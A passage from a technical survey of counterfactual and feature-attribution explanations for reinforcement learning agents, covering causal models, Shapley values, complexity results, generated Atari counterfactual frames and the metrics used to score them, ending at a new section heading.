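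When Gross and colleagues increased the number of jobs to seven, five of these policies had completion probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. The saliency rankings of the 82 policies had already differed. For example, some put fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while others reversed the two. The rankings combined gradients from all possible states, including ones the taxi never reached in the five-job task. The policies may have acted differently in those states, so the different rankings do not necessarily mean that the policies had different reasons for the same actions.

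## Counterfactual questions about a single feature

Someone might ask whether a car that braked in front of a red sign would also have braked in front of a blue one. This question is counterfactual because it concerns a situation that differs from the real one. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a counterfactual explanation as an account of how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. Such explanations are designed to change as few features as possible, and the simplest change only one. They are common for classifiers, but Saulières notes that they are still under-represented in reinforcement learning.

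### What the policy would do and what would have happened

The question "Would the car have braked if the sign had been blue?" is about the policy. A tester can answer it by setting the colour to blue, leaving the other features alone and running the policy once. The question "Would the car have hit the obstacle if the sign had been blue?" is also about the world, because the answer depends on how quickly the car slows down, whether the obstacle moves, and what the car does at every later step.

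A feature can affect the action without affecting the outcome. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a vehicle that follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction the arrow points right, so the vehicle turns right. Turning left would have led to an equally short route, so the arrow determines the vehicle's action but does not affect its return.

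*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses such questions for language models, using Judea Pearl's three-step ladder. The lowest step concerns whether two things occur together, the next whether changing one changes the other, and the highest whether changing it would have made a difference in one particular case. Evidence for a lower step does not justify a claim about a higher one. For a deterministic policy, the top two steps coincide, because nothing random comes between the state and the action. For a stochastic policy, running it on the altered state gives the new action probabilities, but not which action the agent would have drawn on that occasion.

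The gap is much wider for questions about the world. Suppose that two treatments each cure half of all patients, and that a patient received the first and was not cured. The second would also have failed if the same people respond to both treatments, but it would have worked if each treatment cures exactly the people the other does not. The cure rates are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to tell whether the second treatment would have cured this patient.

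Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, deal with this problem by adding a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and some random noise. They use a version called Gumbel-Max, in which the next state is

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s} \left\{ \log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s} \right\}.$$

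Here $P$ is the ordinary probability of each next state, and the noise terms $U_{t,s}$ follow a Gumbel distribution, so each state occurs with its probability under $P$. To answer a counterfactual question, the method infers which noise values fit what happened, keeps them, changes the action and recomputes the next state.

In this model, a change can replace the observed outcome with a different one only if it increases the different outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the treatment example, switching treatments leaves both probabilities the same, so under this model the patient would still not have been cured. This answer comes from the model's assumption, since the data fit the opposite answer equally well.

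Tsirtsis and colleagues then search for the best alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most $k$ actions. The search works backwards from the last step. For each state and each number of changes still available, it compares keeping the original action with switching to the best alternative.

They applied this method to records of 73 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were eleven themes a therapist could choose for a session. Changing a few themes would have improved the estimated outcome only modestly for most patients, but by more than 3% for a fifth of them. For one patient, up to three changes would have improved it by 9.5% on average, mostly by replacing work on thought patterns with work on activities when the depression was getting worse. A clinical psychologist considered this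 sensible.

Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends heavily on the causal model they chose. The transition probabilities are another weakness because they came from the therapists' choices. If therapists chose themes partly because of something the severity score did not capture, the estimated effects of the themes could be wrong.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses causal models to explain why an agent did not take another action. The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others and labels the arrows with actions. Regression on the agent's recorded play then estimates the size of each effect.

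Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The method follows the arrows from each action to the reward and reports where the two paths differ. In the paper's example, the agent had one depot, but the model associated building barracks with having three. The resulting explanation was that more depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

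This explanation describes what a depot is good for in the game, which may not be why the policy built one. The method's only information about the policy is its recorded play. An agent that always built a depot at that point, whatever the state, could get the same explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) uses the policy more directly by replacing one action and then simulating the steps that follow with both the policy and a learned model of the environment.

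### Measuring the effect of one feature

Questions about the policy are easier to turn into measurements. Let $s_{j \leftarrow x}$ be the state $s$ with feature $j$ set to $x$ and everything else unchanged. The flip share of a feature is the share of states in which some value of that feature would change the action:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\left\{\pi(s_{j \leftarrow x}) \neq \pi(s) \text{ for some } x\right\}.$$

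The mean effect is the average change in the action probabilities when the feature takes another value at random:

$$M_j = \mathbb{E}_{s,x}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_{j \leftarrow x})\big)\right],$$

where TV is the total variation distance. For a deterministic policy, this is the probability that a random change to the feature changes the action. The smallest flipping change is the least that the feature has to move in a given state before the action changes:

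$$m_j(s) = \min_x \left\{ |x - s_j| : \pi(s_{j \leftarrow x}) \neq \pi(s) \right\}.$$

Here are all three for the car that brakes when $2v + [c = \text{red}] - d + 0.5 > 0$:

| Feature | States in which it can flip the action | Mean effect | Average smallest flipping change, where one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Speed | 24 of 36 (66.7%) | 0.44 | 1.3 |
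| Colour | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | 0.17 | 1 |

Changing the distance can change the car's action, except at speed 2 with a red sign, where the car brakes at every distance. Changing the speed can also change the action, except at distance 0, at distance 1 with a red sign, and at distance 5 with a blue sign. Switching the sign between red and blue changes the action only at distance 1 and speed 0, at distance 3 and speed 1, and at distance 5 and speed 2.

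Distance has the higher flip share, but speed has the higher mean effect. Distance has six possible values and speed has three, so distance has more chances to flip the action at least once. Flip share therefore tends to favour features with many values. The mean effect avoids this bias, but it depends on how often the tester tries each value. Neither figure gives the direction of the effect, so a tester should also record that red makes the car brake.

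Testing only small changes can miss important features. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent's action changed per unit change in a feature. In Blackjack, the total of the player's hand scored zero at most steps because adding or subtracting one point did not change the decision, even though the total is crucial. Measuring the change in the Q-value instead gave more reasonable scores.

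But a Q-value can also change for reasons unrelated to the choice of action. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent decides how much to water a crop, and pests reduce the expected yield without affecting the right amount of water. They therefore recommend measuring the action by default and using the Q-value as a supplement.

Changing one feature at a time also misses combinations. At distance 5 and speed 0 with a blue sign, the STACHE search finds a braking state three steps away, but reaching one by changing only the distance takes five steps.

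Single-feature questions can also test an explanation. If $e(s,j,x)$ is the action that an explanation predicts after the change, its counterfactual accuracy is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{s,j,x}\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{e(s,j,x) = \pi(s_{j \leftarrow x})\right\}\right].$$

High accuracy can be misleading because many changes don't affect the action. The car's 36 states allow 288 single-feature changes, and the action stays the same in 180 of them. Someone who knew the current action and always predicted it would stay the same would be right 62.5% of the time. For colour alone, the same prediction would be right in 30 of 36 cases but wrong in all 6 where colour matters. Accuracy on the changes that flip the action is therefore worth reporting separately.

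### What the criterion adds

Anyone who can run a policy on a given state can answer these questions about it. This is as true of a neural network with millions of weights as of the car's one-line rule, so being able to get an answer does not make a policy interpretable. To be useful, the criterion must require more than an answer.

One stricter requirement is that a person can work out the answer without running the policy. A person can do this for the car's rule by adding a few numbers, but cannot in practice do it from a network's weights. This requirement is a form of simulatability, since predicting the action in an altered state is no different from predicting it in any other state.

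The rule can also answer for a whole range of states at once. Running the policy at distance 3 and speed 2 shows that the car brakes there. The rule also shows that at speed 2 the car brakes up to distance 4 if the sign is blue and at every distance if it is red. With 36 states, a tester could get the same result by running the policy in all of them. But if speed could take any value between 0 and 2, no finite number of runs could rule out a change of action somewhere between the tested speeds, unless the tester knew something about the policy's form.

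The criterion is also a good test of whether an explanation is true. For example, changing the sign's colour shows that "the car brakes when the obstacle is close for its speed" is wrong. But the explanation has to be precise enough to predict what the car will do after the change. "The car pays attention to the sign" is compatible with braking for red, braking for blue, or doing either depending on the distance.

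Madumal and colleagues did a related check on their causal models in six tasks, using the equations to predict the agent's next action and comparing the predictions with what the agent did. With the best of three regression types for each task, accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II, 86.0% in Cart Pole, and between 69.7% and 74.2% in three others. It was only 56.9% in BipedalWalker, whose continuous actions the method does not handle well.

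These figures are for states from the agent's own play. They do not show whether the models would predict the action correctly if one feature were changed, and that prediction is harder if the features always varied together in the recorded data. A fairer test would alter the states in this way, run the real policy on them and compare its actions with the predictions.

### How hard the questions are to compute

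In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) turned the idea of answering over whole ranges into a formal comparison. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a particular question if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first class. Their models take $n$ yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. For a policy, the output could be whether it brakes.

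They compare free binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may merge, with linear models and with neural networks. Here are their results for four questions:

| Question | Trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features flip the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these given feature values guarantee the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
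| Is there a set of at most $k$ feature values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs give a "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds a solution, and most researchers believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check instead. Researchers believe $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder still. The class #P covers counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding one is easy.

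The linear case shows why the form of a model matters. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2 \ge 0$, and all three features are 1, so the sum is 4. Switching off features in order of contribution, largest first, flips the output with the fewest changes. Switching off $x_1$ lowers the sum to 1, and switching off $x_2$ as well lowers it to −1, so two changes are needed. Other combinations don't need to be tried, because no other pair would lower the sum further.

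For a tree, the calculation starts at the leaves and works upwards. At each node, the method counts zero changes for the branch that matches the current input and one for the other branch, then keeps the route that reaches the opposite output with fewer changes. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so neither shortcut works in general. With 20 features, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes, but more than a million inputs in total.

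In these results, questions about neural networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about trees or linear models, which supports the common view that networks are less interpretable. Trees and linear models are each easier on one question. It is hard to find the shortest guarantee for a tree's output, and hard to count a linear model's "yes" inputs exactly, although Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient method can approximate this count closely. They also find, under some technical assumptions, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36.

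The results matter less for the single-feature questions in this section than they might seem to, because changing one feature in one state takes one run of the policy, whatever its form. Computing an exact flip share is harder. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if and only if feature $z$ is on and the remaining features meet some condition. Changing $z$ flips the output exactly when they meet it, so computing the flip share amounts to counting all the ways to meet the condition, which is #P-complete for networks.

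But estimating the flip share takes little computation. With 10,000 randomly chosen states, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Sampling fails when flips are rare. If a feature matters in one state in a million, a sample of this size will miss it about 99% of the time, which could be a serious problem if the car crashes in that state.

The comparison also covers only the worst case within each class, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. It measures difficulty relative to the size of the model, which can favour trees because they may need to be much larger to express the same rule. A linear model for "at least 11 of 20 features are on" needs 20 equal weights and a threshold. A decision tree for the same rule needs at least 1,024 leaves, because every path must check at least ten features before the output is certain.

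Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive, and most definitions tie interpretability to human understanding. Later theoretical work, such as *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), applies the same approach to models that combine several simpler ones.

Finally, their framework treats every combination of yes-or-no values as a possible input. If six such features stood for the car's six possible distances, switching on a second one would put the obstacle in two places at once. The policy would still choose an action, but the action would be hard to interpret.

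### Features that depend on one another

In most tasks, some features cannot change independently. Delfosse and colleagues' game states contain both the current and the previous position of each object, so changing only the ball's current position also changes its apparent speed. A large enough move gives a speed that the game never produces. A network may respond arbitrarily to such a state, so its response reveals little about how it normally chooses actions. With image input, the tester also needs a realistic picture of the altered state, from the game or an image generator.

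One remedy is to change the dependent features as well, which Wang and colleagues do with a causal model. In their example, a car has to reach the end of a road as fast as possible and stop there. Its state contains its speed, its distance from the start and its distance to the end. Under the best policy, the car accelerates fully until it has just enough distance left to stop, then brakes fully. This policy uses only the distance to the end.

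Changing only the distance from the start has no effect on this policy, and a saliency map would score that feature zero. But the road has a fixed length, so a car further from the start must be closer to the end. When Wang and colleagues let the distance to the end change as well, the scores for both distances peaked at 0.502, around the moment the car starts to brake.

Both results are correct, because they answer different questions. The policy does not use the distance from the start, yet the car would have acted differently if it had been further along the road. Wang and colleagues prefer the causal score and point out that ignoring the relations between features can produce invalid states. But their method needs a known graph of these relations, and it learns the equations, including the one for the action, from recorded play. Errors in any of the equations carry over into the scores.

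The causal score can also hide the kind of flaw testers most want to find, such as a Pong agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle. If a causal model moves the paddle whenever the tester moves the ball, the agent will react to the paddle, and the ball will get a high score even though the agent ignores it.

Another remedy is to use only combinations of features that really occur. Beechey and colleagues do this with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are the $n$ features and the payoff is the probability of the action. Let $\tilde\pi(C)$ be the probability of action $a$ when the agent knows only the features in the set $C$. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

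$$\phi_j = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!} \left[\tilde\pi(C \cup \{j\}) - \tilde\pi(C)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all features. This is the average change in the probability when the agent learns feature $j$, over all the orders in which it could learn the features. Together, the values add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

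A policy needs a complete state to act, so the method has to fill in the unknown features somehow. With conditional sampling, it averages over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features:

$$\tilde\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s').$$

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, estimates these probabilities by running the agent and counting how often it visits each state. The alternative, marginal sampling, draws the unknown features from the visited states while ignoring the known ones, so it can combine values that never occur together.

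Conditional and marginal sampling give different Shapley values for the vehicle that follows road signs. It meets only two signs, one with a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and one with a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. Suppose that its policy follows the arrow and ignores the distance. With conditional sampling, either feature identifies the sign and therefore the turn. At the first sign, each feature alone raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25. With marginal sampling, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0, but the calculation includes signs that do not exist, such as a left arrow with a distance of 10 miles.

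Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional sampling. They argue that a policy's response to an undefined state is uninterpretable. They also argue that it rarely matters that conditional sampling can credit an unused feature, because trained networks tend to use every feature to some extent. The second argument is weaker, because testers often want to know how heavily a policy uses a feature, and conditional sampling can give a large value to a feature that has almost no effect on the policy's output.

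If every roadside sign the car has encountered was red, both kinds of sampling miss the effect of the sign's colour. They fill in unknown features from states that all have red signs, so learning the colour never changes the average, and the colour's Shapley value is zero. Yet turning the sign blue would change the action in 3 of the 18 states with a red sign.

Even when sampling covers all the values, a feature's Shapley value does not show whether changing that feature alone would change the action. Suppose that all 36 of the car's states are equally likely. At distance 3 and speed 1 with a red sign, the Shapley values for braking are 0.24 for colour, 0.11 for speed and 0.07 for distance. Distance has the smallest value, but moving the obstacle one unit further away would stop the car from braking, just as turning the sign blue would.

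Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a 16-square version of the puzzle game Minesweeper, which requires 65,536 sets, and describe this as close to the feasible limit. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for estimates that take less computation, based on the same conditional distribution.

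*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses conditional sampling for agents that play Atari games, partly because masking features can give a policy inputs unlike any it has encountered. The features are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. Sampling can keep these numbers realistic, but a question such as "what if the seventh number were higher?" has no obvious meaning in the game. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in every recorded state, so its Shapley values were close to zero. Those values are correct for the recorded states, but they don't show whether the agent would act differently in other states.

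A simulator lets the tester study unfamiliar but possible states more directly. The tester changes a variable inside the game, and the game's own code computes the consequences and draws the screen. Atrey and colleagues' experiments in ToyBox worked this way. The code is already a causal model, so the tester does not have to learn one from data. If the simulator can also save a state and replay it with the same random numbers, the tester can find out what would have happened later in the episode.

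This requires access to the simulator, which testers rarely have for real-world tasks, and the simulator may be inaccurate. Testers also still have to decide what should change together, since moving one object can be a fat-hand intervention.

When two features normally move together, a tester can change both at once and then change only one. In Pong, the tester can move the ball once with the opponent's paddle following it and once with the paddle held still. An agent that tracks the ball should respond both times, while one that relies on the paddle should respond only when the paddle moves. The second state is unusual, but the game can produce it, as Blüml and colleagues' variant with a motionless opponent shows.

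## Generated counterfactual states and how they are scored

When a policy acts on images, testing a counterfactual means redrawing the frame, and several methods train a neural network to do this. The user chooses a different action, and the method looks for a small change to the frame that would make the policy take that action. Saulières counts only five methods that explain an agent's action with a counterfactual state.

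### Redrawing a frame for a different action

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built the first such method for Atari games. It splits the trained agent's network in two. The first part, $A$, turns a frame $s$ into a list of 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$. The last layer turns $z$ into action probabilities, $\pi(z)$. The researchers then train three more networks on frames from the agent's play:

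- an encoder $E$, which compresses the frame into 16 numbers
- a discriminator, which tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers
- a generator $G$, which redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities

The encoder learns to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible, so the encoder's 16 numbers should describe everything in the frame except what affects the action. The generator has to get the rest from the action probabilities. Without the discriminator, the generator did not use the probabilities, because the 16 numbers were enough to redraw the frame.

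To get a counterfactual, the method needs new action probabilities. Setting the chosen action to 100% could produce strange images, because the agent seldom has such probabilities. Olson and colleagues therefore train another pair of networks, $E_w$ and $D_w$, to compress $z$ into 128 numbers and restore it, in such a way that points near each other stand for internal states the agent could plausibly have. Starting from the original frame's point, the method searches for a point $z_w$ that minimises

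$$\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big),$$

where $a'$ is the chosen action. The first term keeps the new point close to the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. The generator then draws a frame from the new probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and colours the cubes it lands on. One generated frame suggests that the agent would have hopped up and to the left if it had already visited the cube to its upper right. Other frames were less successful. In one Seaquest frame, the generator drew the player's submarine twice, which never happened in the training data.

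### Spotting an agent that cannot see its own ship

Olson and colleagues used Space Invaders to test the method on people with no machine learning expertise. In the first study, 30 people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but the gap was almost a full point and there were only 30 raters, so this hardly shows that the two look equally real.

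In the second study, 60 people had to work out which of two agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship, but both agents scored about equally well. Participants watched a video of each agent and gave an answer, then studied 20 frames with counterfactuals and answered again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals, while the other half saw the closest real frames, from 25 million steps of play, in which the agent had taken a different action.

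| Counterfactuals | Found the faulty agent, videos only | Found it after the counterfactuals | Also named the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody could name the fault from the videos alone, although random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, such as having many more aliens, so participants could not tell which difference mattered.

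The 90% is impressive, but the task suited the method because participants only had to notice that the ship never moved in the frames generated for the faulty agent. Olson and colleagues also used a setting for this agent that makes the changes larger, which may have made the pattern easier to see.

### Translating frames from one action to another

The search by Olson and colleagues finds an internal state that leads to the chosen action, but it does not check whether the agent would take that action when shown the finished frame. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) made this check in *GANterfactual-RL* and found that the agent usually would not. They proposed a simpler method based on software that translates images between categories, such as photos of horses into photos of zebras. In their method, each category contains the frames in which the agent takes a particular action.

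A generator $G(s,a')$ redraws frame $s$ as one from the category of action $a'$. A second network learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action from a frame. The generator's training has three aims: the new frame should pass as real, the second network should predict $a'$ for it, and translating it back should restore the original. The last aim adds the penalty

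$$\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1 ,$$

which discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

The method needs only recorded frames and actions, so it works for any kind of agent. Agents repeat the same routes and use some actions much more than others, so the recordings need to have duplicates removed and actions balanced. When Huber and colleagues skipped these steps, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 59% to 45% for one agent.

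The comparison of the two methods used three Pac-Man agents, trained with different rewards, and the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study. Validity is the share of generated frames on which the agent takes the intended action.

| Agent | Validity, new method | Validity, older method | Pixels unchanged, new method | Pixels unchanged, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard reward | 0.59 | 0.28 | 73% | 33% |
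| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 0.46 | 0.20 | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, faulty | 0.53 | 0.17 | 96% | 94% |

The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so choosing at random would match the intended action 20% of the time in Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders. For four of the five agents, the older method was therefore no better than chance or barely better. Participants could still use its frames to find the faulty agent because they only had to see which object never changed. The frames are much less useful for learning what would make an agent turn left, because the agent so often doesn't take the intended action in them.

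The new method also fails about half the time in Pac-Man. One reason may be that the second network only imitates the agent, so a generated frame can change that network's output without changing the agent's action. Another may be the lack of motion in the generated input. The agents normally receive four consecutive frames, from which they can detect motion, but the method generates only one, so they were given four copies of it.

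Saulières shows the frames that both methods generate from one Ms. Pac-Man frame when the requested action is a move to the left. Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the older method's frame and partly visible in the new method's.

Huber and colleagues also ran a user study with the three Pac-Man agents. Participants saw five frames per agent and had to pick the objects that mattered most to that agent's strategy, for a maximum of three points. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 points, the 28 who saw counterfactuals from the older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw counterfactuals from the new method averaged 1.65. The new method's group scored statistically significantly higher than each of the other two.

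Part of that advantage may come from uneven exclusions. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded participants for reasons that included never looking at the counterfactuals. This removed seven people from the new method's group and none from the group without counterfactuals, which may have kept its careless participants.

Although participants who saw counterfactuals showed better understanding, they were no better at choosing which agent should play for them when the goal was to score more points or survive longer. They were also no more satisfied with what they had seen, and several complained about visual flaws in the generated frames.

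### Counterfactual states that the agent can reach

Both methods search for states that look similar. Gajcin and Dusparic object that states in reinforcement learning follow one another, so two states can look almost the same and yet be many steps apart. They used a method designed for classifiers to generate a chess position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. The position closely resembled the original, but no sequence of legal moves led to it, so a player could not use it as advice.

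They also distinguish explanations of the past ("Had your income been higher, the bank would have approved your loan") from advice about the future ("If you raise your income, the bank will approve your next application"). For a classifier, the two differ only in wording, but for an agent, the explanation requires a search through alternative pasts and the advice requires a search through possible futures.

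Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search the possible futures. For a state $x$ and a chosen action $a'$, their method looks for a sequence of actions $\mathbf{a}$ that leads to a state where the agent would take $a'$. It prefers sequences with a low value of

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S .$$

$R$ is the number of actions in the sequence. $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the policy itself would choose those actions. The paper calls this fidelity, although it concerns the path to the counterfactual, not the truth of an explanation. $S$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes $a'$ at the end, which matters when chance affects the outcome. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each part.

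The method builds a tree of possible futures, mostly extending the branches that look best so far. To estimate $S$, it runs each sequence ten times in a simulator. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent would not take $a'$ and returns the best remaining state.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared this method with a version of GANterfactual-RL on two small grid tasks. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees grow back and block its path. Their method found a counterfactual in 75.4% of cases in the dragon task and 80.75% in the other, and all of these were valid because it discards invalid ones. GANterfactual-RL always returned a state, but only 58% and 46% of its states were valid, respectively. Most of their method's failures were reasonable. In 80 of its 123 failures in the dragon task, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

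In a user study, 121 people saw counterfactuals for two agents in the dragon task and then predicted the agents' actions in new states. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's, a significant difference. No group went without counterfactuals, so it is unclear from the study whether either kind helped. When asked which agent suited a goal such as keeping costs low, the RACCER group was right 53.2% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.6%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

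Reachability is useful for advice, but requiring it can hide a policy's flaws. A driver cannot change the colour of a roadside sign, so a search through the car's possible futures would never produce the state with a different sign colour that exposes the policy's reliance on red signs. Preferring actions that the policy would take anyway narrows the search further, to states where features may always vary together.

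### Better actions instead of different states

When actions are continuous, almost any change to the state changes the action slightly, so "a different action" is not a useful target. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead which small changes to a recorded sequence of actions would have earned more reward. They measure the change as

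$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta},$$

where $a_i$ is the original action at step $i$, $a'_i$ is the new one, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then train a second policy to earn a high return while keeping $D$ low.

The division gives heavy weight to changes in small actions. With $\delta = 0.01$, raising an insulin dose from 1.00 to 1.03 units adds about 0.03 to $D$, while raising it from 0 to 0.03 adds 3. The method therefore avoids suggesting a dose where the original policy gave none, even if a small dose would have helped.

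Dong and colleagues tested the method on simulated diabetes patients and on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad. In one example, changing the insulin doses over an hour raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. In Lunar Lander, the method found a better sequence in 81% of test cases, compared with 61% for rerunning the original policy. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, reports an overall success rate of 50–80%, but the rate was 31% for a version that had to use a fixed action in some Lunar Lander states.

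These counterfactuals show how an agent could have done better. They explain little about why it acted as it did, because the improved actions come from a different policy.

### What the scores measure

Researchers usually compare methods with some of the following scores:

| Score | What it measures | How researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the agent takes the intended action | Share of counterfactuals on which it does |
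| Proximity | How small the total change is | 1 minus the average change per pixel or feature |
| Sparsity | How few features change | Share of pixels or features that change, or that stay the same |
| Plausibility | Whether the state could occur | Share of counterfactuals that obey the rules of the task |
| Reachability | How quickly the agent could get there | Number of actions from the original state |
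| Diversity | Whether a set of counterfactuals shows different reasons | Number of counterfactuals and average distance between them |

For an image $s$ with $n$ colour values between 0 and 255, and its counterfactual $s'$, Huber and colleagues use

$$\text{proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_1}{255\,n}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_0}{n},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts them. A high sparsity is good here. Gajcin and Dusparic report the share of features that do change, so a low figure is good in their papers.

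Proximity is not very informative for Atari frames. Both methods scored at least 0.992 for every agent, because most of the screen is background. Deleting a ghost of 100 pixels from a frame of 160 by 170 lowers proximity by less than 0.004, however much the ghost matters to the game. A method that returned the original frame would get perfect proximity and sparsity but a validity of zero, so none of these scores is a good measure of a method on its own.

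Sparsity and proximity scores can conflict, even among valid counterfactuals. For example, a car at distance 5 and speed 0 with a blue sign brakes if the distance alone changes by five units. It also brakes if the speed rises to 2 and the sign turns red, a total change of three units. The first counterfactual scores better on sparsity because it changes only one feature, while the second scores better on proximity because its total change is smaller.

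A driver can't learn from either choice what will happen next. Suppose that each time the car drives on, it gains one unit of speed, up to 2, and then moves closer by its new speed. After one step it is at distance 4 and speed 1 and still drives on. After two steps it is at distance 2 and speed 2, and it brakes. This second state is the quickest counterfactual to reach, but it is five units from the original state and changes two features, so a method that used only proximity and sparsity would reject it.

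### Do the scores match people's judgements?

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven scores for counterfactuals with the ratings of 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals on accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and how satisfying they were. The counterfactuals explained the predictions of a classifier, not a reinforcement learning policy, on three tabular datasets about edible and poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

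Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating. It measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six scores, including proximity and sparsity, all had correlations below 0.1 in size.

The results also differed between datasets. Several scores correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms, several correlated positively for obesity, and none correlated significantly for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But their rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so the correlations would imply the opposite preferences unless they reversed the ratings first.

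Combining the scores did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average even the best kind predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it may have missed moderate ones.

It is unclear how far this applies to agents. The study did not include reachability, and it defined "diversity" differently, as how unrelated the changed features are within one counterfactual. It also measured people's opinions, which can differ from their understanding. In the Pac-Man study, the new method's counterfactuals helped people identify strategies but did not make them more satisfied. A score could therefore predict what people learn from a counterfactual even if it does not predict how they rate it.

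Higher validity may help people understand agents. In both user-study comparisons that included GANterfactual-RL, the method with higher validity also led to better understanding. But validity and plausibility are not enough. The real frames in the Space Invaders study did well on both, yet fewer people found the faulty agent after seeing them.

### A bike-sharing system

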